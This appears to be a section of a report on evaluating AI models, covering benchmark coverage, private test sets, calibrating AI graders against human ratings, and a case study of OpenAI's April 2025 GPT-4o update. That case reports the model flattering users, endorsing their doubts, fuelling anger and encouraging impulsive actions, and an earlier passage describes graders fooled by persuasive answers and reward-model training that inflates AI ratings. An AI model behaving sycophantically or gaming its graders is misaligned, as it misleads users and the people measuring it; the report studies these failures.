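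Mercor also measures how much of the economy is covered by benchmarks. Its *A benchmark map of the US economy* used an AI model to match the prompts of 29 benchmarks to a government list of 18,797 work tasks. Mercor estimates that Americans spend 90% of their working hours on tasks with little or no benchmark coverage, and says it hopes to help fill the gaps. It acknowledges that omitting benchmarks makes coverage look lower. It left out benchmarks with fewer than 25 public tasks but included its own, APEX, whose private prompts it could read. It checked the AI model's matching against human experts only on APEX, so the accuracy on other companies' benchmarks is less certain.

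Publishers that are not vendors may still rely on vendors. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark from the research firm SemiAnalysis, which worked with 14 specialised data partners to make 206 tasks.

Many recent benchmarks keep their questions or answers private so that models cannot learn them in training. Benchmarks that do this now make up 60% of Artificial Analysis's main index. OpenAI recommends this approach and gives its own GDPval as an example, in which professionals write the tasks privately and trained reviewers grade each answer as a whole. However, secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to find errors. FutureHouse and Alibaba could find the faults in Humanity's Last Exam because anyone could read its questions and answers. A vendor that keeps its test private could still let independent experts check a random sample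 under a confidentiality agreement, and publish the error rate.

An error rate acceptable one year may be too high the next, so benchmarks also need regular replacement. Artificial Analysis dropped its version of GDPval from its main index in October 2026. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking* page still lists that version as an additional test, along with versions of APEX-Agents and the medical test HealthBench.

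### Comparing AI graders with people

Most answers to open-ended tasks have no key, and human graders are slow and expensive, so evaluators often use an AI model. To calibrate it, they have people grade a sample of the same answers. Suppose the sample shows that the AI grader passes 95% of good answers and 10% of bad ones. If a share *t* of all the answers are good, the share it passes is

0.95t + 0.10(1 − t)

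An observed pass rate of 78% therefore means that 80% of the answers are good.

This correction works only while the grader keeps making mistakes at the same rate. Suppose a new model is no better but writes more persuasively, so the grader passes 20% of its bad answers. The observed pass rate rises to 80%, and the old correction turns this into 82.4%. Evaluators would report a 2.4-point improvement that did not happen. They can avoid this by having people grade a fresh sample whenever the model changes.

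When there is no agreed set of good answers, evaluators can only check whether the AI grader agrees with people as well as people agree with each other. In their study of translations at Apple, Almaghout and colleagues tested this by replacing one human annotator at a time with an AI model and measuring agreement again. They also compared which passages people and models had marked as errors. The table gives their results for a public set of English–German and Chinese–English translations. A score of 1 means two graders marked the same things, and 0 means their marks did not overlap.

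| What the graders marked | Two people | A person and an AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Any error, if the marked passages overlap | 0.51 | 0.39–0.44 |
| Mistranslations | 0.37 | 0.32–0.37 |
| Major errors | 0.45 | 0.31–0.43 |
| Minor errors | 0.33 | 0.12–0.17 |
| Punctuation errors | 0.28 | 0.02–0.06 |
| Passages with no errors | 0.10 | 0.00–0.15 |

The best AI graders came close to people on mistranslations and major errors but were much worse at minor ones. Minor errors matter more as translation improves, because good systems differ mostly in these. The researchers used Gemini 2.5 Flash and three open-weight models, mostly with reasoning switched off, so stronger graders may now do better. People did not agree well with each other either. Two people rarely agreed that a passage had no errors, so a model that matched them slightly more often was not necessarily right.

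Small changes in an AI grader's setup can greatly affect how often it agrees with people. Whitehouse and colleagues tested AI graders on pairs of chatbot answers from Meta's MENLO project, whose annotators had high chance-corrected agreement (0.84). GPT-4.1 reached the same verdict as people (one answer better, the other better, or a tie) on 42% of pairs when it rated each answer separately, and on 59% when it saw both together. Giving AI graders the written rubrics also helped, mainly when they saw one answer at a time.

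After further training on the human ratings, one of Meta's models gave ratings that matched people's about as well as people's ratings matched each other. The researchers then used a smaller trained grader as a reward model to improve a chatbot. Both people and AI evaluators rated the chatbot higher afterwards, but the improvement was 0.6 larger in the AI evaluators' ratings. A developer who looked only at those ratings would have overestimated the progress, even though trained graders had matched people well on the original answers.

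### What testers noticed about GPT-4o

People who test a model can also notice problems that none of the scores measure. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it markedly more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, and it also endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that some of its testers had noticed something wrong before the release.

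These testers were OpenAI's own experts, who know its published rules for model behaviour and spend time talking to each new model. Some said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. None explicitly reported sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but its pre-release checks did not include a test for it.

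The model did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it in a live comparison seemed to like it. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update because of the testers' impressions alone. It released the model, and later said this was "the wrong call".

The live comparison was a poor check for sycophancy. The update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal, and OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the signal that had been limiting sycophancy. The comparison then measured success partly by the same kind of rating. If users reward a model for agreeing with them, it will score better in both training and the comparison. The testers, by contrast, judged the model against OpenAI's rules, which explicitly discourage sycophancy.

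By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version of the model on Monday, which took about 24 hours. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, and let some users try new models early and comment on them directly. Behaviour problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality can now block a release, even if testers' impressions are the only evidence and the other measurements look good.

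These testers had a direct channel to the people who decided on the release, with no vendor in between, but it was not enough. Their warning was vague, but a researcher who had asked them for the conversations that felt wrong might have recognised the pattern and measured how often it occurred. Annotators working for a vendor would have found the same impression harder to pass on, especially if they could only choose between two answers.

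Hindsight makes the warning easy to overrate. OpenAI does not report how often testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out to be harmless. If testers had doubts about most of those updates, blocking every release they doubted would have stopped many good ones, and OpenAI would have needed a way to tell which doubts were serious.
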